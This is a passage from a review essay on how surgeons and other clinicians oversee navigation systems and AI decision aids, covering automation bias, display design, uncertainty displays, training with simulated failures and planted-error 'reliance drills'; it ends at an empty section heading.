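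Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, write that detection rates fell when doctors returned to unaided colonoscopy after periods with AI, and that this fits a loss of skill through disuse. But the doctors in the Polish study were still using AI on other days, so they hadn't returned to unaided work. Pedersen and colleagues did test a return to unaided work and found no significant decline. Vaishya and Vaish also cite an experiment in which clinicians became less accurate when AI gave them wrong advice. This is evidence of automation bias, but it doesn't show how well those clinicians could work without AI.

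Their argument is stronger when they distinguish a system that shows where an implant is from one that recommends where to put it, and they get a little support from Nelson and colleagues' pilot study, at least for beginners. But their table of what dependence on AI might do to trainees, which includes weaker diagnostic reasoning and less tolerance of uncertainty, is a list of predictions. They present no measurements of orthopaedic surgeons' unaided performance before and after using AI.

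Much of the rest of their argument is an analogy with aviation. They point out that the FAA advises airlines to keep pilots in practice at flying by hand, and they recommend something similar for surgeons. The advice shows that a regulator takes the risk seriously, but it isn't evidence about how quickly surgeons forget.

Some data from aviation suggest that different skills fade at different rates. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it, but they had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. The experiment didn't test the same pilots before they began using automation, so it can't prove that they had lost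 these abilities. If the pattern carries over to surgery, experienced surgeons would keep their skill with a drill but might lose some of their ability to work out where the drill is, which matters more for noticing a bad registration.

Surgeons may have some protection against losing skill that pilots lack. A surgeon using navigation usually still sees tissue and gets some practice at recognising it in every operation, while a pilot in cloud sees nothing outside. This protection is weakest in keyhole operations and behind bone, where surgeons also rely on navigation most.

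It is reasonable to say that reliable automation can erode experts' checking, at least when they have other work to do. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that complacency affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. But most of this evidence comes from simulations lasting hours, not from years of use. The evidence that guidance erodes experts' underlying skill is much weaker, since it comes mainly from three months of colonoscopies during a national change in screening.

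A hospital about to buy its first navigation system could test the claim fairly cheaply. It could ask its surgeons to locate hidden structures in model heads without navigation, repeat the test every year, and compare the results with those of surgeons at a hospital that doesn't have a navigation system.

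## Changing what the guide shows

Manufacturers have little control over a surgeon's habits, but they decide what appears on the screen. They could move the guidance closer to the patient, have it mark hazards, replace an automatic stop with an alarm, show how large the error might be, or add a second program that checks the registration. Any of these changes might help a surgeon notice a bad registration, or might only make the surgeon feel better informed. Researchers' conclusions about them will therefore depend heavily on how they measure success.

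### Two scores for reliance

The simplest way to measure calibrated reliance is to record separately how often people follow the guide when it is right and how often they reject it when it is wrong.

A surgeon can have high average accuracy and still do very badly when the guide is wrong. Suppose a guide is right in 95 operations out of 100. One surgeon follows it every time. Another follows it in 92 of the 95 good cases and rejects it in three of the five bad ones. If rejecting a bad position counts as a correct decision, both surgeons are right 95% of the time. But the first follows the guide into all five errors, while the second follows it into two and needlessly doubts three correct positions, each of which might take a minute to check with the pointer.

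Ratings of trust are even less informative. Both surgeons might rate their trust in the guide at 95 out of 100, which matches its reliability. Although the first surgeon's trust is right on average, it doesn't help in the five operations where the guide is wrong.

Some experiments can't measure the second score. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians with different levels of experience diagnosed chest X-rays using advice that experts had verified. Some of the advice included marks showing where the problem was. The less specialised physicians benefited from the marks and rated marked advice more highly. But because all the advice was correct, someone who believed everything would have got a perfect score for reliance. We therefore can't tell whether the marks helped people judge the advice or just made them more likely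 to follow it.

Even when the guide makes mistakes, there may be too few to study. If it is wrong in 5% of cases, an experiment with 200 cases contains only ten errors. A surgeon who rejects six of the ten might have a true rejection rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Researchers therefore usually plant extra errors, though this may make participants more suspicious.

A person may also reject a wrong position without having considered the guide at all. To account for this, researchers can ask for an estimate before and after the guidance appears, then look at the cases where the first estimate and the guide disagreed.

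### Moving the guidance closer to the patient

A surgeon who uses a separate monitor has to look away from the wound. *A Wearable Navigation Display can Improve Attentiveness to the Surgical Field* (2016) tested whether a small display worn like glasses would help. Twelve people without surgical experience had to place a pen on a plastic thigh bone at the right point and angle, and press a button whenever red lights on the bone came on. The lights brightened over three seconds so that a sudden flash wouldn't attract attention.

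The guidance appeared on a monitor 1.5 metres away, on a wearable display just above the line of sight, or on one directly in front of an eye.

| Display | Time to respond to the lights | Position error | Angle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the eye | 2.24 s | 0.40 mm | 2.07° |
| Above the eye | 2.63 s | 0.43 mm | 2.08° |
| Monitor | 3.78 s | 0.30 mm | 1.61° |

People responded about 1.5 seconds faster with the display in front of the eye than with the monitor, but they placed the pen slightly less accurately, by 0.1 mm in position and half a degree in angle. The 0.1 mm is trivial compared with a typical registration error. The loss in angle matters a bit more, since half a degree moves the end of a 5 cm screw by 0.4 mm.

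This seems to contradict the experiment in which airline pilots took longer to respond to an obstacle on the runway when they had a head-up display. The most likely explanation is that the pilots had no reason to expect an obstacle. The people with the plastic bone had been told to watch for the lights, which came on again about four seconds after each response. Putting the guidance near the bone saved them from looking back and forth. That should help a surgeon monitor bleeding, which surgeons expect, but the result is weak evidence that the surgeon would notice a stray screw.

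The wearable display was also safer than it sounds, because it couldn't outline a nerve in the wrong place on the live view. It didn't track the wearer's head or try to line up its drawings with the bone. Bad registration would still make it guide the pen to the wrong place. People responded faster still when the display sat in front of their non-dominant eye, taking 1.92 seconds instead of 2.56. Placing it there would be an easy improvement if the result held up in more than 12 people.

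Herrlich, Tavakol and colleagues (2017), in *Instrument-mounted displays for reducing cognitive load during surgical navigation*, put the guidance closer still by attaching a 39-gram smartwatch screen to the needle. Twenty-five students steered the needle towards a tumour in a model liver. They rated their workload at 27 out of 100 with the small screen and 38 with a monitor off to the side. Their speed and accuracy were about the same with both. When both screens were available, they looked at the small one for two thirds of their screen time.

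A lower workload might leave more attention for the patient, but Herrlich and colleagues didn't test what their participants noticed. The participants could instead have used the spare effort to watch the smaller screen.

A more radical option is to hide the guidance most of the time. With an on-demand overlay, the surgeon presses a pedal to see the outlines, plans the next movement, and releases the pedal to work on the bare view. This would remove clutter and perhaps reduce tunnelling, since the surgeon couldn't follow the outlines while they were hidden. But the surgeon may hold the pedal down throughout the difficult parts, where tunnelling would do most harm. A good test would repeat the experiment with the severed optic nerve, giving some surgeons a permanent overlay and others a pedal, and record how long they kept the pedal down.

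### Cues that point at what people miss

Designers can also make a display direct attention away from itself. *A Study on Improving Attention Redirection in Complex Systems* (Peillard, Cunin and colleagues, 2024) describes several earlier attempts in control rooms and simulators. One system blanked the part of the display that had captured the operator's attention and showed a message there for a few seconds. Another tinted the display red-orange for 0.3 seconds. Both helped people detect alarms, but they are intrusive, and few surgeons would want the display to go blank while they are drilling.

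Gentler reminders helped less. In one experiment, a red outline blinked when people spent too long on a task. It had no benefit and made them worse at some tasks. A green outline around the task they should do next improved some of their work, but neither outline helped them spot alarms at the edge of the display. Apparently, telling people that they are looking in the wrong place helps little unless they are also told where to look.

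Peillard and colleagues gave people that information in their own experiment. Eighteen participants wore an augmented-reality headset in front of a 75-inch touchscreen. They earned points by dealing with simulated drones in the middle of the screen, and lost points if they did not press a faint alert in one of the corners within five seconds. In one condition the headset drew a red line towards the active alert, in another it showed a small map of the corners, and in a third it showed nothing.

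| Headset display | Alerts missed | Time to deal with an alert | Drone tasks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 3.45 s | 19% |
| Small map | 12% | 2.71 s | 16% |
| Red line | 10% | 2.51 s | 16% |

Each person had about 100 alerts in each condition, so the red line saved roughly 18 of them. Performance on the drones didn't suffer, and people reported less effort and frustration.

However, the software had information about every alert. A navigation system can't draw a line towards a loose screw unless something has detected the screw, and a surgeon who gets used to the lines may search less for everything else. In the experiment with the hidden nuclear devices, people missed 28% of the devices near uncued targets and 47% of those near cued ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a surgeon misses 28% of hazards when working without a cueing system. With the system, the surgeon misses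 10% of the hazards it cues and 47% of those it fails to detect. The system would then have to detect just over half of all hazards before it reduced the total number of misses. The hazards it fails to detect are also likely to be unusual ones, which the surgeon is least prepared for.

The participants also expected the alerts, as Peillard and colleagues point out. The experiment shows that a cue can help people divide their attention between two known tasks. It didn't measure whether anyone had tunnelled in the strict sense, or track eye movements.

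### Alarms or automatic stops

Researchers who had tested navigated control on medical students later compared it with a less forceful system, a distance alarm, in an experiment published in 2015. Eighteen surgeons performed a simulated mastoidectomy with navigated control, with the alarm, and with no guidance.

The alarm improved safety and reduced physical strain as much as navigated control did, but it had less effect on the length of the operation and the surgeons' workload, and it did less harm to their situation awareness. The researchers concluded that systems that only provide information are better overall than systems that take over part of the decision.

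The result on situation awareness is the most encouraging for an overseer who must notice errors, because a surgeon who has kept track of the anatomy can check the guide against it.

The finding on safety is less certain, because injuries are rare. If surgeons with an alarm still injured something in one operation out of 20, an experiment with 18 surgeons would have a 40% chance of recording no injuries. We also can't tell from the comparison which system is better when the registration is wrong.

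Designers can allow for some registration error by setting the alarm to sound earlier. Suppose the error in the direction of a nerve has a standard deviation of 1.3 mm. To sound before contact in 99% of operations, the alarm has to go off when the displayed distance is about 3 mm. But if the surgeon needs to work 2 mm from the nerve, this alarm will also sound in 78% of operations where the drill is where it should be, and surgeons would soon learn to ignore it.

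Here the alarm has an advantage over the automatic stop. A surgeon can look at the bone, touch a landmark and carry on despite the alarm. An automatic stop with the same margin would make the operation impossible until somebody switched it off, which would leave the surgeon with no protection.

### Showing how large the error might be

A system can show the safety margin to the surgeon instead of building it into an alarm. This requires an estimate of the target registration error, which the formula from the first section can provide.

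*Visual display for surgical targeting* (Regodić, Bárdosi and colleagues, 2021) describes a display of this kind built for a surgical microscope. The surgeon sees a small square for the target, a dot for the sideways position of the instrument's tip, and a ring that shrinks as the tip approaches the right depth. Ellipses around the dot and the square show the 95% confidence region for the sideways error. If the statistical model is right, the true position falls inside this region 95% of the time.

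In the earlier example of four markers in a 12 cm square, the expected target error was 1.9 mm. For an instrument pointing straight down, most of that error is sideways, with a standard deviation of 1.3 mm in each direction. The ellipse is then a circle with a radius of 3.2 mm. If the screen shows the carotid artery 4 mm to the side, the artery lies only 0.8 mm outside the circle, a margin that crosshairs alone would not show.

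However, the circle covers only the errors included in the model. If a knock to the reference frame shifts everything 3 mm sideways, the circle stays the same size, but the true position falls inside it 46% of the time instead of 95%. Brain shift would have a similar effect. A surgeon who takes the circle literally may be more confident in a bad registration than one who has only crosshairs and a vague sense that navigation can be a few millimetres off.

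Regodić and colleagues tested their display on 14 people who searched for hidden targets in Lego models. The display made them faster and more accurate than conventional scan images did. But the researchers checked the registration only by eye, with a probe, and did not measure the target error. So the experiment supports the simple dot and ring, but does not show whether the ellipses were the right size or whether anyone used them.

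### When displayed uncertainty helps

Understanding the display perfectly won't help if the uncertainty it shows is wrong. Suppose, as before, that the surgeon's own estimate has a standard deviation of 4 mm, and that the guide's is usually 1 mm but occasionally 5 mm. The surgeon gives each estimate the ideal weight for the uncertainty the display shows.

| Guide's real standard deviation | Displayed | Typical error of the surgeon's combined estimate |
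|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1 mm | 1.0 mm |
| 5 mm | 5 mm | 3.1 mm |
| 5 mm | 1 mm | 4.7 mm |
| 1 mm | 5 mm | 2.5 mm |

When the guide is bad and the display admits it, the surgeon's error falls from 4.7 mm to 3.1 mm. When the guide is good but the display raises a false doubt, the error rises from 1.0 mm to 2.5 mm. A display that raises many false doubts could easily do more harm than good. (The surgeon's best response to a large displayed uncertainty is to measure something, which these figures leave out.)

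*Are Registration Uncertainty and Error Monotonically Associated?* tested whether one computed uncertainty deserves this kind of trust. In 23 pairs of ultrasound scans from patients with brain tumours, software matched features between an early scan and a later one. It then estimated how the tissue between those features had moved and calculated an uncertainty for each point. The researchers measured the actual error at landmarks the software hadn't used.

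The rank correlation between uncertainty and error averaged 0.29 for landmarks marked by hand and 0.40 for landmarks found by a program. If the two quantities follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a surgeon who used the uncertainty to guess which of two points had the larger error would be right about 60% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers compared small regions instead of points, the correlations were consistently low.

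The mathematics suggests a reason. In this method, a point's uncertainty depends on how far it is from the matched features, but not on how far those features appear to have moved. If the software matches a blood vessel to the wrong vessel, it will confidently put everything nearby in the wrong place. The uncertainty map will show that area as one of the safest. (In the researchers' own illustration, red marks the areas of low uncertainty, which is the opposite of what most people would assume.)

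Newer methods may do better. Cho (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, describes two studies from 2025. One measured how well several uncertainty scores track actual registration accuracy, and the other, by Geshvadi and colleagues, mapped how confidence varies across the surgical field during a virtual tumour removal. Cho says only that such scores could potentially give operators an indication of confidence. Machine learning doesn't automatically provide that indication, because most ordinary neural networks produce a single answer with no sign of whether the case resembles anything in their training data, as *Fluoroscopy-Guided Motion Management in Particle Therapy* points out.

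A crude label can still be useful. Radiographers at a Norwegian hospital used an AI tool called BoneView on 1,052 emergency X-ray examinations. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiographer judgment still essential in AI-assisted x-ray*, the tool raised 77 false positives and labelled 57% of them "doubtful". A radiographer who double-checked the doubtful findings would therefore have looked again at about 44 of the 77.

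We would also need to know what share of correct findings the AI labelled doubtful to tell whether the label tracks error. If that share were also 57%, the label wouldn't help distinguish correct findings from incorrect ones. Nor could the label help with the 24 false negatives, because there was no AI finding to label.

The best evidence that people can use a machine's changing confidence comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a simulator, with a decision aid that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice, judged the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

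Those pilots could hardly have benefited if the confidence had been unrelated to the aid's accuracy. They also got quick feedback, because an iced aircraft soon handles badly if the pilot responds wrongly. The experiment gives a good reason to build such displays for surgery, but surgeons rarely learn the true error, so they would have much less chance to find out how reliable the confidence is.

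A more modest approach is to let the surgeon judge the registration directly. Condino, Cutolo and colleagues (2023), in *Registration Sanity Check for AR-guided Surgical Interventions*, tested an overlay that adds virtual copies of visible landmarks, so the user can see whether each copy lines up with the real landmark. Thirty-six people judged 114 images this way. The advantage is that the surgeon doesn't have to trust the system's estimate of its own error, but the check only works for landmarks that are in view.

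### A second opinion from AI

Perhaps another program could detect misalignments that people struggle to see. Researchers neglected this idea for years. *The Impact of Machine Learning on 2D/3D Registration for Image-guided Interventions* (2021) found only four studies that used machine learning to verify whether an X-ray and a CT scan were aligned. All four programs worked from a few summary numbers rather than the images or overlays. Two performed well on a fairly large amount of clinical data, but one needed several objects to register and the other needed two X-ray views at right angles. Cho describes an automatic check from 2015 that failed in more than 6% of cases even in the application it was designed for.

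A second program is most useful if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. According to *Proof‐of‐concept study of artificial intelligence‐assisted review of CBCT image guidance*, many checking tools in radiotherapy score the similarity of two images in the same way as registration software, so they add little as a second safety check. If the software chose the wrong vertebra because the score there was high, recalculating the score will give the same high result.

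A neural network trained on good and bad alignments might learn to detect other signs of misalignment. *Automated quality assurance of rigid brain CT/MR image registration* applies such a network to brain scans for radiotherapy, where many clinics still rely mainly on staff checking the alignment by eye.

The Johns Hopkins study in which five engineers judged X-ray alignments tested what happens when people work with a network like this. The engineers judged some alignments alone, some with the AI's verdict, and some with the verdict and an explanation. The first version of the study gave these accuracies:

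| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | About 55% |
| People with AI and explanations | About 68% |
| People with AI | About 71% |
| AI alone | About 76% |

The AI's advice seems to have helped, but the people who had it were right in 71 cases out of 100, while the AI was right in 76. If they corrected six of its 24 mistakes, for example, they must also have wrongly overruled it in 11 of the 76 cases it got right. The published averages don't show the actual numbers of corrections and wrong overrulings. With only five people, the difference between 68% and 71% means very little.

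None of these figures is impressive, because rejecting every alignment would have scored about 72%, which is higher than the people with AI scored and no more than four points below the AI alone.

A revised version of the study again found that the AI alone had the highest accuracy, but it also reports that people working with the AI had better sensitivity, specificity and precision (the share of positive verdicts that are correct) than "standalone approaches". Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so if these people had beaten the AI on both over the same cases, they would have beaten it on accuracy too. Some of the improvements may be over people alone, or the researchers may have weighted the cases differently for different measures.

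The revised version found that people had a significantly lower workload with the AI than without it. Explanations made them feel that they understood its predictions better, but did not significantly change their trust or workload. An overseer who feels less burdened and better informed is not necessarily better at rejecting the AI's mistakes, so a larger study should report separately how well overseers reject them.

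### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

The case for explanations is that they let the overseer inspect the algorithm's reasoning. *Fluoroscopy-Guided Motion Management in Particle Therapy* argues that explanations can reveal when an algorithm relies on a coincidental pattern instead of a medically meaningful one. If a program rejects an alignment and highlights the edge of a metal instrument as the reason, the surgeon can reasonably discount the rejection.

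An explanation can help an overseer catch the AI's errors only if it looks different when the AI is wrong. Suppose the program accepts a bad alignment and highlights the top edge of a vertebra, where the outline happens to fit. The explanation is truthful, but a surgeon who looks only at the highlighted edge will become more confident in the alignment, even though the mismatch is at the other end of the bone.

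A study in which ten sonographers estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images gives some support to this worry. The AI's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction could easily be due to chance. Explanations made the sonographers more confident without significantly changing how much they trusted or relied on the model. Some sonographers did worse with explanations than without, so their patients would not benefit from the average improvement.

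### What a person adds to a better judge

Even if the AI judges alignments more accurately than people do, one reason to give a person the final word is that the two together can be more accurate than the AI alone, provided they make different mistakes and someone combines their opinions sensibly.

Suppose an AI and a surgeon read the same X-ray, the AI with a d′ of 2 and the surgeon with a d′ of 1. With a balanced threshold, the AI is right 84% of the time and the surgeon 69%. If their errors are independent and the AI reports a suspicion score, the best combination has a d′ of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, and is right 87% of the time. To achieve this, the surgeon has to give the AI's score twice as much weight as their own impression. If the surgeon instead gives their own impression twice as much weight, accuracy falls to 81%, which is worse than letting the AI decide alone.

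So the possible gain is 3 points, and it could easily become a loss. In practice the gain would probably be even smaller, because both judges are looking at the same picture and can't see anything it leaves out.

The surgeon can contribute much more by bringing evidence that the AI doesn't have. In the earlier example, touching a good landmark gave a d′ of 2.1 for a 3 mm error. Combining that check with the AI's assessment raises d′ to 2.9 and accuracy to about 93%. The surgeon may also know that someone bumped the reference frame ten minutes ago, or that the patient's spine has an extra vertebra.

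This suggests using the AI to decide when to measure, instead of asking the surgeon to agree or disagree with it. In the earlier example of 1,000 alignments, 50 of them bad, an AI with a d′ of 2 and a balanced threshold would flag 42 of the bad ones and 151 of the sound ones. If a one-minute landmark check settled each flagged case, the team would find 42 errors in 193 minutes, compared with the 35 that the overseer working by eye found in 225 minutes.

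The AI would still accept eight bad alignments. A surgeon who measured only when the AI flagged an alignment as doubtful would leave those eight unchecked, relying on the absence of a warning as the Royal Majesty's officers did when their alarm never sounded.

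## Changing how the overseer checks

A surgeon who checks the guidance at fixed moments can catch errors that no alarm or second program has flagged. But these checks are useless if they only repeat the system's own output, as the hourly position plots on the Royal Majesty did.

### Touching a landmark

A landmark check starts before the operation. The surgeon picks several points that are easy to find both on the scan and on the patient, preferably on bone, spread around the target, and not among the points the computer will use for registration. The surgeon also decides how large a mismatch is too large. A limit of 3 mm might do for planning a skull opening, but it would be far too generous for drilling beside a nerve. During the operation, the surgeon then follows these steps:

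1. Put the tip of the pointer on the landmark by sight and touch, without looking at the screen.
2. Look at the screen and judge how far the crosshairs are from the landmark, and in which direction.
3. Repeat this at the other landmarks, including one as close to the target as possible.
4. Do it all again after anything that could have moved the patient or the reference frame, such as draping, attaching retractors or a bump, and again just before a critical step.
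5. If the mismatch exceeds the limit, stop using the guidance until a new registration brings it back below the limit.

The order of the first two steps matters because a surgeon who watches the screen while placing the pointer can slide the tip a millimetre or two until the screen and the anatomy seem to agree. Setting the limit beforehand also matters, because registering again takes time and a surgeon who finds a mismatch of 3.5 mm mid-operation will be tempted to accept it.

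Medtronic (2021) gave similar instructions to surgeons who use its StealthStation navigation system for needle biopsies. It tells them to confirm the system's accuracy visually before they navigate, and to stop using it if it seems inaccurate and they can't correct it. It also asks them to check that the depth gauge drawn on the screen matches the displayed distance to the target. This check can reveal a fault in the drawing but not a bad registration, because the gauge and the distance both depend on the registration.

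A single touch is fairly imprecise. In the earlier example, touching one good landmark revealed 55% of 3 mm faults. If the surgeon averages the mismatch at three such landmarks, this rises to about 73% with no more false alarms, assuming the guide's error is the same at all three.

Some faults will escape even a careful surgeon:

| Fault | Does touching a landmark reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone has knocked the reference frame | Usually, if the surgeon checks again afterwards |
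| The scan is reversed left to right | Yes, at a landmark away from the midline |
| The alignment has rotated around a point near the landmark | Only at landmarks farther away |
| The brain has shifted inside the skull | Not if the landmark is on bone |
| The surgeon touches the same wrong bump as during registration | No |
| Software has labelled a nerve in the wrong place | No |
| The drill is bent or badly calibrated | Not if the surgeon checks only with the pointer |

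Checking a landmark near the target limits the error that a rotated alignment can hide. If the alignment has turned by two degrees around the landmark, the landmark still lines up exactly, but a target 8 cm away is off by 2.8 mm.

Automatic registration makes a deliberate check more important, because the surgeon no longer touches landmarks during registration. In August 2019, Medtronic wrote to hospitals that used automatic registration to place electrodes deep in the brain. According to the FDA notice *Medtronic Recalls StealthStation Auto-Registration Feature*, surgeons should assess accuracy after automatic registration and before navigating. The FDA (2020) traced the inaccuracies to undetected patient movement.

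### Judging before looking

Overseers can commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. A surgeon might put the pointer on the landmark, or say "the artery is about 3 mm deeper than the drill," before looking at the screen. The order matters because people who have already seen a figure tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring.

An experiment published in 2021 tested this with 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace whichever ingredient contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and gave a reason, but it was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, and some of them also saw a note when the AI's confidence was low. Others faced one of three small obstacles: answering first, clicking a button to see the suggestion, or waiting 30 seconds for it. The table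 shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| Questions | No AI | Immediate advice | Advice with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The obstacles helped people resist wrong advice, but people facing them still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. The 19-point gain on those questions, a quarter of the total, would by itself have raised the overall score by nearly 5 points, but the overall score rose by only one. People facing an obstacle therefore probably made less use of the advice when it was right. The three obstacles worked about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over waiting.

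Participants also found the obstacles more complicated, and when the advice was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that let its staff choose the design might well end up with no obstacle. Surgeons have far more at stake than participants choosing a substitute for rice, so they may need less of a push to think, but they are busier.

In a medical trial, clinicians did not clearly benefit from answering before they saw an AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The 3-point difference in final scores could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps,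 though, the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by about 9 points. Among people who followed the instructions, answering first added about a minute and a half per case.

The AI scored 87% alone, so these clinicians mostly gained by agreeing with it. The trial is therefore little evidence of which order protects better against a wrong answer. Among clinicians who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

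Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved pattern puzzles and rated their confidence before seeing an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. The analysis accounted for who was right, so people seem to have held on to confident answers whether or not those answers were right.

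In a stricter version of the practice, the person never sees the machine's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions that an AI answered with low confidence, getting 76 wrong. Showing people the AI's top two answers helped them when the AI was right but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of each question, without seeing the AI's answers, did not show this pattern. On a ship, this would mean asking a lookout which buoys are visible without mentioning which one the map predicts.

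Judging first can't make a poor estimate more precise. A surgeon whose unaided eye is typically off by 4 mm will still be off by 4 mm after saying the number aloud, so the practice is most useful when the surgeon has a landmark to touch or some other good evidence. Surgeons also can't do it for every movement, since the purpose of a navigation system is to provide continuous guidance, but they can usually spare an extra minute before a critical step.

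### Training with real failures

Training courses commonly warn people that a machine can fail. The experiments suggest that experiencing a failure works better, although the benefit may be narrow.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault, and the students could check the diagnosis by clicking on individual readings. During training, the researchers told all the students that the aid might fail, but only half of them saw it fail, when it raised no alarm for two of their ten faults.

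Later, when the aid missed a fault during the main test, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. When the aid missed a second fault, the two groups missed it at similar rates (22% and 18%), apparently because the first group had learned from one real failure what they hadn't learned from the warning.

At the end of the test, the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had learned that the alarm could stay silent had not become more suspicious of the diagnosis. In an earlier experiment with 24 participants, experiencing wrong diagnoses made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but it didn't make them watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

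Trainees probably need to experience each kind of failure. A surgeon who has practised with a knocked reference frame may still trust a wrongly labelled nerve. A simulator could present both, along with a distance alarm that fails to sound and a scan aligned to the wrong vertebra. Some failures should be impossible to detect from the display alone, so that trainees learn to check with the pointer.

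Experiencing the right kind of failure, such as a wrong diagnosis, can help a good deal. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students on a similar simulation. Of the 44 who had never seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis, nine followed one at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one before. Whether the aid had given five or 20 correct diagnoses in the meantime made no significant difference.

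Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped at least one relevant reading. The other five had looked at all of them, but four seemed to have taken in little of what they saw. A rule to look at the readings would not have helped those four, because they had already done so, but requiring them to state what each reading showed might have.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review Manzey also co-wrote, concluded in the same year that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible if "prevent" means eliminate, since two of the 44 participants still followed the wrong diagnosis. These experiments lasted hours or days, and nobody knows whether a surgeon who experienced a failure in a simulator would still check more carefully a year later.

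The evidence for general education about AI is weaker. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. They had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

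Physicians whose AI recommendations were all correct scored 84.9%, and those whose recommendations included some errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

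The trial can't show whether the training reduced the bias, because every physician in it had been trained. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. To find out, researchers would have to assign the training at random too, creating four groups in which trained and untrained physicians receive either correct or faulty advice.

The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may have arisen because correct advice helped one group, rather than because faulty advice misled the other. If physicians working alone would have scored 73%, the faulty recommendations did no net harm. That seems unlikely, given how often people in other experiments follow wrong advice, but the trial doesn't rule it out. Either way, physicians who had taken the course still did worse with faulty advice than with correct advice, so completing such a course doesn't prove that someone can catch an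 AI's mistakes.

### Planting errors on purpose

Training wears off, and a reliable guide gives people few reminders that it can fail. An organisation can remind them by inserting errors into the machine's output during normal work. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) call this a reliance drill and compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. People pass the drill if they notice and reject the planted error.

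Airports have long done something similar. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray picture of an ordinary bag, then notifies the screener that the threat was artificial. Screeners see more threats this way and get immediate feedback, and the airport can measure how many each screener catches.

People are more likely to miss a threat when threats are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. In later experiments, Wolfe's team found that rarity made people less ready to report a target, but no worse at telling targets from harmless objects. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold for reporting them when targets became rare again.

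If the same is true of surgeons, planted errors would make them more willing to reject a registration, but no better at recognizing a wrong one. In the earlier example of 1,000 alignments, an overseer tired of false alarms rejected 5% of the sound ones and caught 20 of the 50 bad ones. If planted errors led that overseer to reject 20% of the sound ones again, the overseer would catch about 35 bad ones but raise about 140 more false alarms. The extra false alarms are worth accepting if a one-minute landmark check can settle each doubt.

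A surgical team can't move the display by 4 mm while someone is drilling next to a nerve. Hunter and colleagues advise weighing realism against risk. In some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, they would allow practice drills only in a separate training environment. A navigation system might introduce deliberate errors during the landmark check, before any instrument enters the patient, and block the procedure until it had removed them. This would still add a new danger, because a software fault could leave a deliberate error in place.

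Suppose such a system planted an error in 2% of operations, while real registrations failed in 0.1%. About 20 of every 21 errors would then be planted, and surgeons might start to dismiss real ones as drills. The system would have to reveal each planted error as soon as the surgeon reported it, so the surgeon would know that any error not identified as planted was real.

Measuring one surgeon's vigilance this way could take 12 years. Estimating a catch rate to within about 20 percentage points takes around 24 planted errors, and a surgeon with 100 navigated operations a year would meet only two a year. A department with 12 such surgeons could estimate its average catch rate in one year. The average is probably more useful, because a low one suggests that the equipment or the procedure is at fault.

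Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that drills can make staff anxious, or so suspicious that they reject good advice. They recommend debriefing staff after each drill and starting with a simple warning for those who fail. Their paper proposes the drills but reports no trial, so direct evidence that planted errors improve the oversight of AI is still missing.

### When a second checker helps

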